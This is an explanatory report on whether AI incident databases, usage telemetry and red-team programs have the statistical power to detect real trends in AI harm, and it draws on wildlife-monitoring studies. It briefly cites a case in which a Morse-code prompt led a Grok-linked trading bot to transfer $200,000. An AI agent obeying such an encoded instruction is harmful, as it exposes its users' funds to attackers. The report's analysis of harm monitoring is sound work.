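# Statistical power of AI harm monitoring: could incident databases, usage data and red-team programs detect a real trend?

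## What a monitoring system must do to detect a trend

AI harm monitoring is the recording of cases in which AI systems injure, defraud, mislead or otherwise harm people. Companies, researchers and governments use the records to learn what goes wrong, how often, and whether the problem is growing. Whether it is growing is the hardest to determine, because recorded harms can increase when actual harm increases, when more people use AI, when someone looks harder for harm, or by chance, and the count alone is not enough to tell which happened.

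Statistical power is the probability that a monitoring system detects a real change of a given size. Ecologists and drug regulators have worked on it for decades. A wildlife survey with low power, for example, can run for years without detecting that a species is declining. AI harm data, which come mostly from incident databases, usage telemetry and red-team programs, raise the same problem.

### Where the numbers come from

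An incident database is a public catalogue of reported AI harms, compiled mostly from news stories. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission. According to Time, the editors merge news reports of the same event into a single entry, so each entry is one event. The September 2026 entries on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* include a case in which an AI note-taking tool added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated alternative. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the events that involve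 an AI harm or a plausible risk of one and merge the duplicates.

The best-known trend claim in the field rests on these two catalogues. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and a peak of 435 in the OECD's monthly count in January 2026. It concludes that both sources show a sharp increase in reported incidents. Other claims concern the mix of harms. In MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to relabel the AI Incident Database's records, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news coverage into 14 themes, some of which gained share while others lost it.

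Usage telemetry is data that a company collects on how people use its deployed AI system and how the system responds. Only the company holds this data, so outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. Each record is a conversation, message, user or account that a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) or an investigator has labeled. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude models had rated with a thumbs up or down for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share of interactions with these signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity.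 The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second.

A red-team program is organised testing in which people or software try to make an AI system behave harmfully. Developers or specialists they hire do much of this testing, and outside evaluators do some. Each record is one attempt, either a prompt or a whole conversation, with a verdict on the response. Trend claims usually compare model versions. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians graded answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 630. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations on the same subject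 but not the number of test conversations, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement could be due to chance. Stanford HAI also finds that developers rarely disclose red-team results on a common set of tests, which would let outsiders compare companies or years.

### False alarms and misses

Each of these claims compares two periods or two models, so it needs a rule for deciding when a difference is big enough to count. The usual rule starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed. The analyst calculates the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. If the probability is below a chosen significance level, typically 5%, the analyst calls the difference "significant" and rejects the null hypothesis.

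The rule can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, is a signal of change when nothing has changed, and the significance level sets its probability. A miss, or type II error, is a failure to signal a real change. Evans, in *Improving Resource Monitoring and Management Through Statistical Power*, written for the US National Park Service, compares a false alarm to a medical test that finds a disease in a healthy patient, and a miss to a test that fails to find the disease in a sick one. Power is one minus the probability of a miss.

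Researchers have traditionally set a strict limit on false alarms but not on misses. Evans points out that this implies a judgment about which error is worse. An analyst who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and a 50% miss rate is in effect treating a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss. Even the common target of 80% power, which means a 20% miss rate, implies a ratio of four to one. Evans argues that in environmental work misses are often worse than false alarms. The same may well be true of AI harm, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation and a miss leaves people exposed to a growing danger.

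Power rises with more data, less random variation, a larger real change and a less strict significance level. Fixing the power and any three of these quantities determines the fourth. Solving for the size of the change gives the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest rise or fall that a system would detect with a stated power. The power here is 80% unless stated otherwise.

### A worked example with yearly counts

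If harms happen independently of one another at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of this distribution equals its average, so the standard deviation, or typical deviation from the average, is the square root of the average. The yearly count of a harm that averages 10 cases will typically differ from that average by about 3 cases, or 32%, while the count of one that averages 1,000 will typically differ by about 32, or 3%.

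Now compare one year's count with the next, using a two-sided 5% level ("two-sided" because the test can signal either a rise or a fall) and 80% power. The arithmetic is easiest with square roots. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, almost whatever the average, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To be significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. To clear that bar four times in five, the true averages must lie a further 0.84 apart, 2.80 in all. If *a* is the old average and *b* the new one, the condition for a detectable rise is

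√*b* − √*a* ≈ 2.80 × 0.71 ≈ 1.98.

To be detectable, a trend must change the square root of the average yearly incident count by about 2. If the average starts at 100 incidents a year, its square root must rise from 10 to about 12, which means the average must rise to about 144.

| Average count in the first year | Smallest detectable rise | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | to about 16 (+300%) | none, even to zero |
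| 10 | to about 26 (+160%) | to about 1 (−90%) |
| 100 | to about 144 (+44%) | to about 64 (−36%) |
| 233 | to about 297 (+28%) | to about 176 (−24%) |
| 1,000 | to about 1,130 (+13%) | to about 879 (−12%) |

The formula is an approximation, and at the lowest counts an exact test would require one or two more incidents to detect a rise. The Poisson assumption is a bigger limitation, because real harms come in clusters (one scam campaign, one faulty software update), which makes counts vary more than they would if incidents were independent. The table therefore shows close to the best that a comparison of two yearly counts can do.

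Changing the required power or the accepted false-alarm rate only modestly changes the smallest increase that monitoring can detect. With a baseline of 100 a year, requiring 90% power raises the smallest detectable average from 144 to about 151, and accepting a 10% false-alarm rate lowers it to about 138. Collecting more data helps more, but the count must quadruple to roughly halve the smallest detectable percentage increase.

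Smaller changes would usually go undetected. A true 20% rise from a count of 100 a year would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four. A true doubling from a count of 10 a year would be missed more than half the time.

Compared with the figures in this table, the rise in the AI Incident Database from 233 to 362 incidents is far too large to be explained by Poisson chance, which would produce such a gap less than once in a million comparisons. The series may have other problems as a measure of harm, but its total includes enough incidents to detect a rise of this size.

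Trends are harder to detect within a particular kind of harm because the counts are smaller. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database editor's review of 148 entries added between May and July 2026, lists 27 under scams and impersonation, 11 under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, and 5 under economic harms such as price-setting and job screening. These are not clean quarterly counts, but even if they were, the chatbot category would have to grow from 11 to about 28 in a quarter before a test could reliably detect the change, and the economic category from 5 to about 18.

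### Why falls are harder to see

A count cannot go below zero, which makes it hard to show that a safety measure worked if the harm was already rare. Suppose a harm that averages 4 incidents a year causes 4 in one year, and a company then eliminates it completely, so the next year's count is 0. If nothing had changed, each incident would have been equally likely to fall in either year. The probability of all four falling in the same year would be one in eight, the same as four coin tosses all coming up the same way. For five incidents the probability is one in 16, which is still above the 5% level. It drops below that level at six incidents, where it is one in 32.

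To detect the complete elimination of a harm, the first year must have had at least 6 incidents. If the harm averages 4 incidents a year, that happens only about 21% of the time. The average would have to be about 8 a year to detect elimination with 80% power.

A fall in harm is harder to detect than a rise, and the difference is severe for rare harms but shrinks as counts grow. Starting from 10 cases a year, the test would detect a doubling nearly half the time and a halving at most a quarter of the time. Evans describes how conservation programmes that work can lose support because monitoring never shows the benefit. A safeguard against a rare AI harm could lose support for the same reason.

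### Noticing, estimating and detecting change

People often confuse detecting a change with two other jobs of these systems: noticing that a new kind of harm exists, and estimating how common a harm is.

A single good record is enough to notice a harm. According to the AI Incident Database, in May 2026 someone used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. We can learn from that case without a significance test, and it would be just as instructive if it never happened again. Incident databases are good for finding such cases. Atherton describes working backwards through local reporting from Kosovo to preserve cases that the international press had largely missed, and warns readers not to treat the resulting clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

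A database can be very likely to reveal that a harm exists and still very unlikely to detect a change in how often it occurs. Suppose a new harm has 300 cases a year, of which one in a hundred reaches the database. The chance that at least one case is recorded that year is about 95%. If the true number then doubles to 600, the expected yearly count rises from 3 to 6, and an exact test would find a significant rise less than one time in ten.

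Usage data is the best source for estimating a level, which requires a known denominator and a consistent definition. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people a week. News stories could not have supplied this figure. But OpenAI also says that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can shift the figure noticeably, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A company can therefore publish useful estimates of the level in two successive years that don't provide a reliable measure of the change between them.

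A measure can track a trend even if it badly misstates the level, as long as it is always off by the same proportion. For example, a catalogue that captured exactly one in fifty harms every year would miss most of the total but, with enough records, would still show the trend reasonably well.

A single successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, and running the same test on two models can show whether the newer one does better on those cases. Neither result measures the level of harm in ordinary use. OpenAI selects its hard conversations because they are likely to draw out bad answers, and it says the error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

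### Low power and bias

A monitoring system can get a trend wrong because of low power or bias. When power is low, the system has too little information to distinguish a real change from random variation, so it typically detects no trend. The remedy is more data, more time or less noise. Bias is a systematic error that pushes the count in one direction, however much data is collected. It can create a false trend or cancel out a real one, and more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

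Anthropic's enforcement figures are a nearly pure case of the bias problem. The company reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). Poisson noise is negligible in counts this large, so even a 0.5% change from 690,000 would be detectable. But it would be absurd to conclude that misuse itself fell by more than a third and then rose sixteenfold.

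Growth in use presumably accounts for some of the increase. The company also expanded its listed grounds for a ban. In August 2025 it listed only breaches of its Usage Policy, but by January 2026 it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The mix of banned accounts may also have changed. Overturned bans equalled about 3% of appeals in each half of 2025 and about 11% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that a larger share of recent bans may have been mistakes.

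The company's reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases rose from 613 to 5,005 to 15,079 over the last three of those half-years, but the measure changed again. The first two figures count pieces of content and the third counts reports. In early 2025 the company described matching uploads against known images, and the 2026 total includes 2,018 reports from a classifier that finds new ones. The classifier cannot be the main explanation for the increase, because 12,614 of the 15,079 reports came from the older matching method. Some of the increase may be a real rise in abuse, but the published totals do not distinguish that from growth in use or wider scanning.

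Both telemetry studies have plenty of data, but either could be biased. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise they found to any single cause. They list several possible explanations, including that users grew more willing to disclose vulnerability and that better models drew fewer complaints about plain incompetence, which would leave the troubling conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and say that better detection may have contributed to the 23-point jump they found. If their 832 accounts split evenly between the two half-years, the standard error on that jump would be only about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, though selection might.

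Bias in how incidents are collected can produce a statistically significant trend even when counts are small. Of the 25 entries that Atherton files under political and civic influence operations, 14 concern Kosovo, and they were included partly because he chose to search that country's press. Without them, 11 remain. If one quarter had 11 entries and a later quarter had 25, the rise would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but all of it could come from one editor's choice of what to read.

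## Telling a trend from ordinary fluctuation: evidence from wildlife monitoring

The calculations so far compared two periods, on the assumption that harms occur independently. Many trend claims are based on longer series of counts, and real counts fluctuate more than they would if events were independent. A hard winter, for example, can kill many birds at once. Ecologists have worked out how long it takes to detect a trend despite such fluctuation, and they have checked their answers against data from hundreds of animal populations.

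### How many years a trend takes to show

The usual method is to fit a straight line to the yearly estimates and test whether its slope differs from zero. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, calculated the power of this test. For modest trends his result simplifies to

*r*²*n*³ ≥ 12 × CV² × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)².

Here *r* is the change per year as a fraction, so 0.1 means 10%, and *n* is the number of equally spaced surveys. CV is the coefficient of variation, the typical deviation of one estimate from the trend line divided by the size of the estimate. It includes both measurement error and real fluctuations. The significance level determines *z*₁, which is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, and the power determines *z*₂, which is 0.84 for 80% power. Their sum is 2.80, the same as in the comparison of two yearly counts.

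If the CV is 0.3, the right-hand side is 12 × 0.09 × 7.85, or about 8.5. For a trend of 10% a year, *n*³ must then reach about 850, which takes ten annual surveys. With six surveys, *n*³ is 216, so *r* must be at least the square root of 8.5/216, or about 0.2. Six surveys can therefore reliably detect only trends of about 20% a year or steeper.

| Annual surveys | Smallest detectable trend, CV 0.1 | CV 0.3 | CV 0.5 |
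|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7% a year | 20% a year | 33% a year |
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 5% | 8% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 3% | 5% |

Time helps so much because each extra survey adds a data point and gives the trend another year to accumulate. Doubling the number of surveys cuts the smallest detectable trend to about a third, while halving the CV only halves it. But a quantity that grows by 10% a year has grown by 136% by the tenth survey, and one that grows by 20% a year has grown by 149% by the sixth, so both have more than doubled before the test can reliably detect the growth.

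The formula also assumes that the analyst already has a good estimate of the CV. Often the CV can be estimated only from the scatter of the same few points around the line, and the test then needs a stricter threshold, taken from the *t* distribution. Link and Hatfield raised this criticism, and Gerrodette (1991), in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends*, agreed that it applies to such data. His original example was a plan to count California sea otters from the air once a year for five years. The 1987 method gave a 72% chance of detecting growth of 10% a year, and the stricter threshold cuts that to 42%. With the same correction, ten surveys in the example with a CV of 0.3 would detect a 10% trend about 73% of the time, and six surveys would need a trend of about 30% a year.

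### Declines that surveys would miss

An analysis of the northern spotted owl, a forest bird of western North America, concluded that the population was stable. Taylor and Gerrodette (1993), in *The Uses of Statistical Power in Conservation Biology*, calculated how likely that analysis was to detect a decline of 4% a year, enough to remove a third of the owls in a decade. The probability was at most 0.64 and probably closer to 0.13. At 0.13, the analysis would miss about seven in eight such declines, so it did not justify calling the population stable.

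Taylor and Gerrodette also studied the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in the Gulf of California. Power to detect a decline falls as a population shrinks, and for the vaquita it was already unacceptably low. They argued that protection of rare species should not depend on first detecting a decline. They warned that if people waited for a statistically significant decline, "the vaquita would probably go extinct first".

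*Of power and despair in cetacean conservation* (Authier, 2020) reports that the estimated vaquita population fell from 567 in 1997 to 245 in 2008, but each estimate had a coefficient of variation of at least 50%. A test on those two estimates alone would give a p-value of about 0.2 or higher, so a fall of more than half would not count as statistically significant. By 2020, fewer than 30 vaquitas remained. Authier adds that it would be excessive to blame low statistical power for the loss.

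The vaquita is an extreme case, but low statistical power is common in marine mammal monitoring. In *Lessons from Monitoring Trends in Abundance of Marine Mammals*, Taylor and Martinez (2007) calculated how often the survey effort of the time would fail to detect a 50% decline over 15 years, which is enough for US law to classify a stock (a separately managed population) as depleted.

| Group | Number of stocks | Share of 50% declines missed |
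|---|---|---|
| Large whales | 23 | 72% |
| Beaked whales | 11 | 90% |
| Dolphins, porpoises and small whales | 69 | 78% |
| Polar bears and sea otters | 6 | 55% |
| Seals and sea lions on land | 13 | 5% |
| Seals and their relatives on ice | 5 | 100% |

The decline is the same size in every row, so the miss rates differ because of how often people survey the animals and how precisely they can count them. For seals and their relatives, the miss rate is 5% on land and 100% on ice. The test was also one-sided, looking only for declines, which gives it more power than a two-sided test would have. Fifteen years later, *Detecting population trends for US marine mammals* (2022) found no trend estimate in the official reports for 80% of 244 stocks. For three well-studied stocks, it estimated that seven surveys over more than ten years were needed to detect a trend.

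*Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends* (White, 2019) is the broadest test of how long monitoring must last. White used data on 822 vertebrate populations, most of them birds, each with at least 35 years of unbroken data. He took every possible shorter run of consecutive years from each series and calculated, for each length, the share of runs with a statistically significant slope. He defined the minimum monitoring time as the shortest length at which that share reached 80%. It averaged 15.9 years. About 72% of the populations needed at least ten years, and 30.7% needed at least 20.

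The monitoring time needed varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 years. White expected long-lived species to need longer monitoring, but lifespan, litter size and similar traits explained very little of the variation. The strength of the trend, the CV and the correlation between years explained most of it. This is a reason to distrust any fixed rule, such as "ten years of data is enough". The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, can classify a species as vulnerable after a 30% decline over ten years or three generations. Among 162 populations with declines that steep, White found that the rule required more years than necessary for many and too few for others.

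Longer records are also less likely to show "no trend". *Synthesis of Population Trends Reveals Seascape‐Wide Reorganisation of Biodiversity* covers 3,058 population trends, from microalgae to birds, of which 1,862 had no clear direction. Weighting each trend by its years of observation raised the share of significant trends from 38% to 66%. Many of the populations with no clear direction may have had too few years of data.

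### Overdispersion and correlated years

Overdispersion is more variation between periods than independent random events would produce. Statisticians often model it with the negative binomial distribution. As *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* sets out, a count with average *μ* then has variance *μ* + *μ*²/*k*, where a smaller *k* means more extra variation. Dividing by *μ*² gives

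CV² = 1/*μ* + 1/*k*.

The Poisson part, 1/*μ*, shrinks as a database records more incidents, but the extra part, 1/*k*, stays the same. If a harm's true yearly level swings by 30%, it will still swing by 30% when editors find ten times as many cases.

The table repeats the comparison of two yearly counts with the extra variation added. Its first column of results is the Poisson case.

| Average count in the first year | Smallest detectable rise, no extra variation | 10% extra variation | 30% extra variation |
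|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +44% | +70% | +242% |
| 233 | +28% | +58% | +234% |
| 1,000 | +13% | +51% | +230% |

With 30% extra variation, going from 100 to 1,000 incidents a year barely changes the smallest detectable rise. Ecologists have run into this limit too. *Incorporating uncertainty in Indigenous sea Country monitoring with Bayesian statistics* assessed a program with five years of underwater video of fish in north-western Australia, and found that using up to four times as many video stations at a site would not improve the program's power to detect change.

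Correlation between neighbouring years is a separate problem. A bad year for a species often follows another bad year, because a drought continues or fewer adults remain to breed. Such a series can drift upward for several years without any lasting trend. Gerrodette warned in 1987 that ignoring this correlation leads planners to overestimate a program's power and analysts to find trends that do not exist.

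If fluctuations in neighbouring years had a correlation of 0.5, the ten surveys in the earlier example would carry only as much information as about four independent surveys (the effective sample size). An analyst who ignored the correlation would raise a false alarm about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Correcting for it would increase the trend needed for 80% power from 9% to about 13% a year.

Strongly correlated populations needed fewer years of monitoring in White's data, but this doesn't show that correlation makes trends easier to detect. His method counts any significant slope as a detection, and correlated series produce significant slopes more easily whether or not a lasting trend exists. His minimum times may therefore be too short for some of these populations.

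Counting the same individual twice also breaks independence. Crewe, Taylor and Lepage (2015), in *Modeling Systematic Change in Stopover Duration Does Not Improve Bias in Trends*, simulated 20 years of daily sparrow counts at a migration stop, where a bird that stays for several days can enter several counts. Even when the length of stay was constant, the power to detect a 20% change over the 20 years was below 6%. When stays grew longer from year to year, the counts rose even though the number of birds did not, because observers were more likely to see each bird and to count it again.

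### How far power depends on assumptions

Every figure above depends on a model of how the population changes and how much it varies. Seavy and Reynolds (2007) object to power analysis on these grounds in *Is statistical power to detect trends a good assessment of population monitoring?* Using counts of red-tailed tropicbirds on a Hawaiian island, they calculated that the power to detect a 50% decline over ten years ranged from 80% to 100% across several reasonable models. They recommend that managers also judge a program by features they can control directly, such as random choice of sites, low bias and a high chance of detecting each animal.

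White replied that the tropicbirds were an easy case. Power never fell below 80% in that example, whereas most of his 822 populations needed at least ten years of monitoring to reach 80%. He agreed that power should not be the only consideration when designing a monitoring program.

The reply shows that low power is common, but estimates of power still depend on assumptions. The tropicbird example understates this problem, because a manager would have reached the same verdict under every model. The assumptions matter more when power is in the middle of the range. For the sea otters, power was 72% under one statistical distribution and 42% under another, and for the owls the plausible range was 13% to 64%. The sensible response is to report power under several assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. A program that has 80% power under the worst plausible model is probably good enough.

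The way a percentage change is defined can mislead. In *Spatially explicit power analysis reveals challenges for a long‐term threatened species monitoring*, Menon, Southwell and colleagues (2026) examined an Australian program that uses poison bait against foxes to protect two small native mammals, the southern brown bandicoot and the long-nosed potoroo. The program has cameras at 240 sites, half in baited areas and half in unbaited areas. The researchers simulated ten more years of monitoring 1,000 times for each scenario. Power to detect a 20% increase in the mammals in baited areas exceeded 80%, but power to detect a 50% decrease in unbaited areas stayed below 60%. Adding or removing 40 sites at random changed power little in either case.

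Menon and colleagues point out that these percentages are on different scales. They measured decreases as a percentage of the sites a species occupies, and increases as a percentage of the sites it does not. If a species lives at 7% of sites, a 50% decrease takes it to 3.5%, while a "20% increase" takes it to about 26%, more than three times the original level. The researchers conclude that the lack of a consistent increase in the mammals in recent years probably reflects a stable population and not a lack of power. The simulations support that conclusion only for very large increases. A doubling from 7% to 14% of sites would be an increase of about 7.5% on their scale, which is smaller than the 10% minimum they simulated.

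Detecting an improvement after a new policy is harder still if nobody knows the earlier trend well. Leung and Gonzalez (2024), in *Global monitoring for biodiversity*, tested whether countries could tell if they were meeting international targets to reverse wildlife loss. They took 62 combinations of country and animal group, such as fish in Romania, that appeared to be declining by more than 1.5% a year, then imagined a policy that stopped the average decline at once. Monitoring would reliably detect the improvement in only 14 of the 62, even with data on thousands of populations.

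In 39 of the 62 cases, power never exceeded 20% and eventually fell towards zero as sampling after the policy increased. This happens because the new data reduce uncertainty only about the later trend. If the earlier data are compatible with no decline, even perfect knowledge of the later trend cannot show that the trend improved. Leung and Gonzalez suggest collecting better data before the policy starts, accepting a lower level of certainty, or comparing the later trend with a fixed limit. Accepting 70% certainty instead of 95% would make the improvement detectable with 80% power in 32 of the 62 cases, with about 250 populations sampled in each.

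### AI incident counts as a time series

AI incident series are much shorter than the wildlife series. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adds a count of 149 incidents for 2023 to the Stanford HAI totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Growth was 56% in the first year and 55% in the second, so the three points lie almost exactly on an exponential curve. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the counts gives a p-value of about 0.003.

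That p-value is not trustworthy. It depends on the scatter around the line, and the middle point is only 0.2% away from the line. Poisson variation alone would typically move a count of 233 by 6.6%, so the near-perfect fit is mostly luck, and three points give almost no information about how much the series normally fluctuates. Estimating the CV from such a short series also generally causes a large loss of power. A trend that the test would detect 80% of the time with a known CV would be detected only about 17% of the time with an estimated one.

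We can instead work out how large the normal fluctuation would have to be to explain the rise. The jump from 2024 to 2025 is significant if the CV of a yearly count is below about 16%. Using all three years raises that limit to about 32%. The rise in recorded incidents is therefore hard to attribute to ordinary fluctuation unless the yearly totals are very erratic, but nobody has measured how erratic they are. The otter researchers estimated their CV by flying the same survey seven times in one winter, whereas the AI Incident Database has only one count for each year.

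News coverage may make incident counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, or about 4.4 reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Reports about the same incident are not independent, so an analysis that treated all 5,300 as independent would underestimate the standard deviation by a factor of at least 2.1. Counting incidents instead of reports avoids most of this problem, but public attention can still produce a burst of separate incidents in the database. The same paper proposes using Google search data to identify such bursts.

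An entry in an incident database may also cover several related events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database sometimes uses one title for a cluster of related events, and that the OECD's monitor tends to pick up composite stories as well as single events.

Waiting for more years is a poor solution, because developers replace their systems every few months. Trend analysis in wildlife surveys depends on measuring the same thing each time, and a ten-year series of chatbot incidents would cover many different chatbots. A series of monthly counts can fit within the life of one system, but it would reliably reveal only large changes. For a harm with about 11 recorded cases a month, Poisson variation alone gives a coefficient of variation of 0.3. Over 12 months, the monthly average would have to roughly double between the first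 month and the last for the test to detect the increase reliably. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the press stays interested in a story, the average would have to nearly triple, because each extra month adds less independent information.

The main advantage of AI monitoring is that some harms grow far faster than any whale population. With a known CV of 0.3, three yearly counts are enough to detect growth of about 80% a year, so a harm that doubles every year would probably show up. Detecting growth of 10% a year would still take about ten counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, describes counts that were low and flat until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and accelerated after 2022. A single straight line would fit that pattern badly because it would average the flat years with the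 steep ones. The change would be easier to detect by comparing the periods before and after it.

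## Why incident counts are not harm rates

A statistically significant rise in an incident database's count shows only that the database is recording more incidents. To tell whether AI has become more harmful, an analyst also needs to know how much people use AI and how much of the harm the database records.

### Three factors in every count

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the data. Multiplying the three gives the average count to expect:

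expected count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 10,000 of them causes harm, and one harm in ten reaches a database. The database then gains about 100 entries. The table shows several ways for that number to double.

| What changed | Conversations | Harm rate | Reporting probability | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
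| Nothing (baseline) | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 200 |
| A more harmful chatbot | 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Much more use of a safer chatbot | 40 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 200 |

In the last row each conversation is only half as risky as before, and the count still doubles.

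A larger database measures the doubling more precisely but does not show what caused it. With Poisson variation, a rise from 100 to 200 entries is compatible with a true increase in the expected count of 1.6 to 2.5 times. For a rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the range narrows to 1.95 to 2.05 times. Every explanation in the table fits the larger counts as well as the smaller ones, because the data contain only the product of the three factors.

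The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, but the harm rate could have fallen over the same period. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. If growth between those dates was steady, the average for 2025 was about 2.6 times the average for 2024. If all AI use had grown at that pace and the reporting probability had stayed the same, incidents per user would have fallen by about 40%. However, the reporting probability may have changed, and many incidents involve deepfake videos or self-driving cars, whose use may have grown at a different pace.

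### How a harm becomes an entry

The formula assumes that each harm produces at most one database entry. The two main databases violate this assumption in different ways.

The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit articles. When researchers examined it in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some also run searches and set keyword alerts. The editors' definition of an incident includes alleged harms and near misses as well as confirmed harms, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

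Incidents can be added to a database years after the harm occurred. Atherton's batch for February to April 2026 includes Croatian scam videos from 2023 and 2024. The database gained 101 entries in August–October 2025, then 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and 148 in May–July 2026. The last increase is larger than Poisson variation would usually produce (p ≈ 0.015), but it is an increase in the cases editors added, not in the cases that occurred. Counting by date of occurrence is difficult too, because editors keep finding older cases. Stanford HAI warns that these additions keep changing the totals for past years.

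According to the OECD, its monitor uses a smaller language model to discard events that seem irrelevant and a larger one to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident requires actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. The models then label each article about the event separately, and the event gets the most common label. An event's label can therefore change from incident to hazard because of how journalists wrote about it.

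The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death linked to a chatbot might produce a news story, a lawsuit months later and a settlement the following year, and the monitor could record three incidents. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been relabelling earlier records to match, but a series that mixes the two methods contains a measurement break. This is a change in definitions, rules, tools or search effort that alters the count without any change in harm.

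These choices lead to very different counts of AI harm. At the time of the comparison in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218, more than six times as many, plus 5,312 hazards. Both have grown since. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton, and the OECD listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards combined in September 2026.

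The OECD monitor records six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database overall, but the ratio depends on the harm, so the two databases may show different trends. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database, a ratio of about 24 to one. Some of that gap may be due to how duplicates were removed, since an incident found in both databases would have to be credited to one.

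The framework's researchers also searched both databases for US cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found an increase, but its size depends heavily on what counts as a case.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor, entries about individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
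| AI Incident Database, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

Most of the OECD's 77 entries for 2025 were repeated coverage or general articles about chatbots and self-harm. The 12 entries in the AI Incident Database included three such general articles and three reports of safety tests. In both databases, the increase in matching entries is statistically significant, but the increase in individual cases is not. The researchers' rule for their search tool is to infer no trend from fewer than three matches in either period, and only the OECD's uncleaned count meets that threshold.

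A single entry can also represent one victim or thousands. The framework's language model estimate of the number of harms behind the AI Incident Database's matching entries was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite stories account for nearly all of the increase. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended.

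*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the OECD monitor out of its analysis of 499 incidents because the monitor is curated automatically and uses a broader definition of an incident. Excluding it makes the data cleaner but does not reveal the level of exposure or the probability that an incident is reported.

### What the published trends measure

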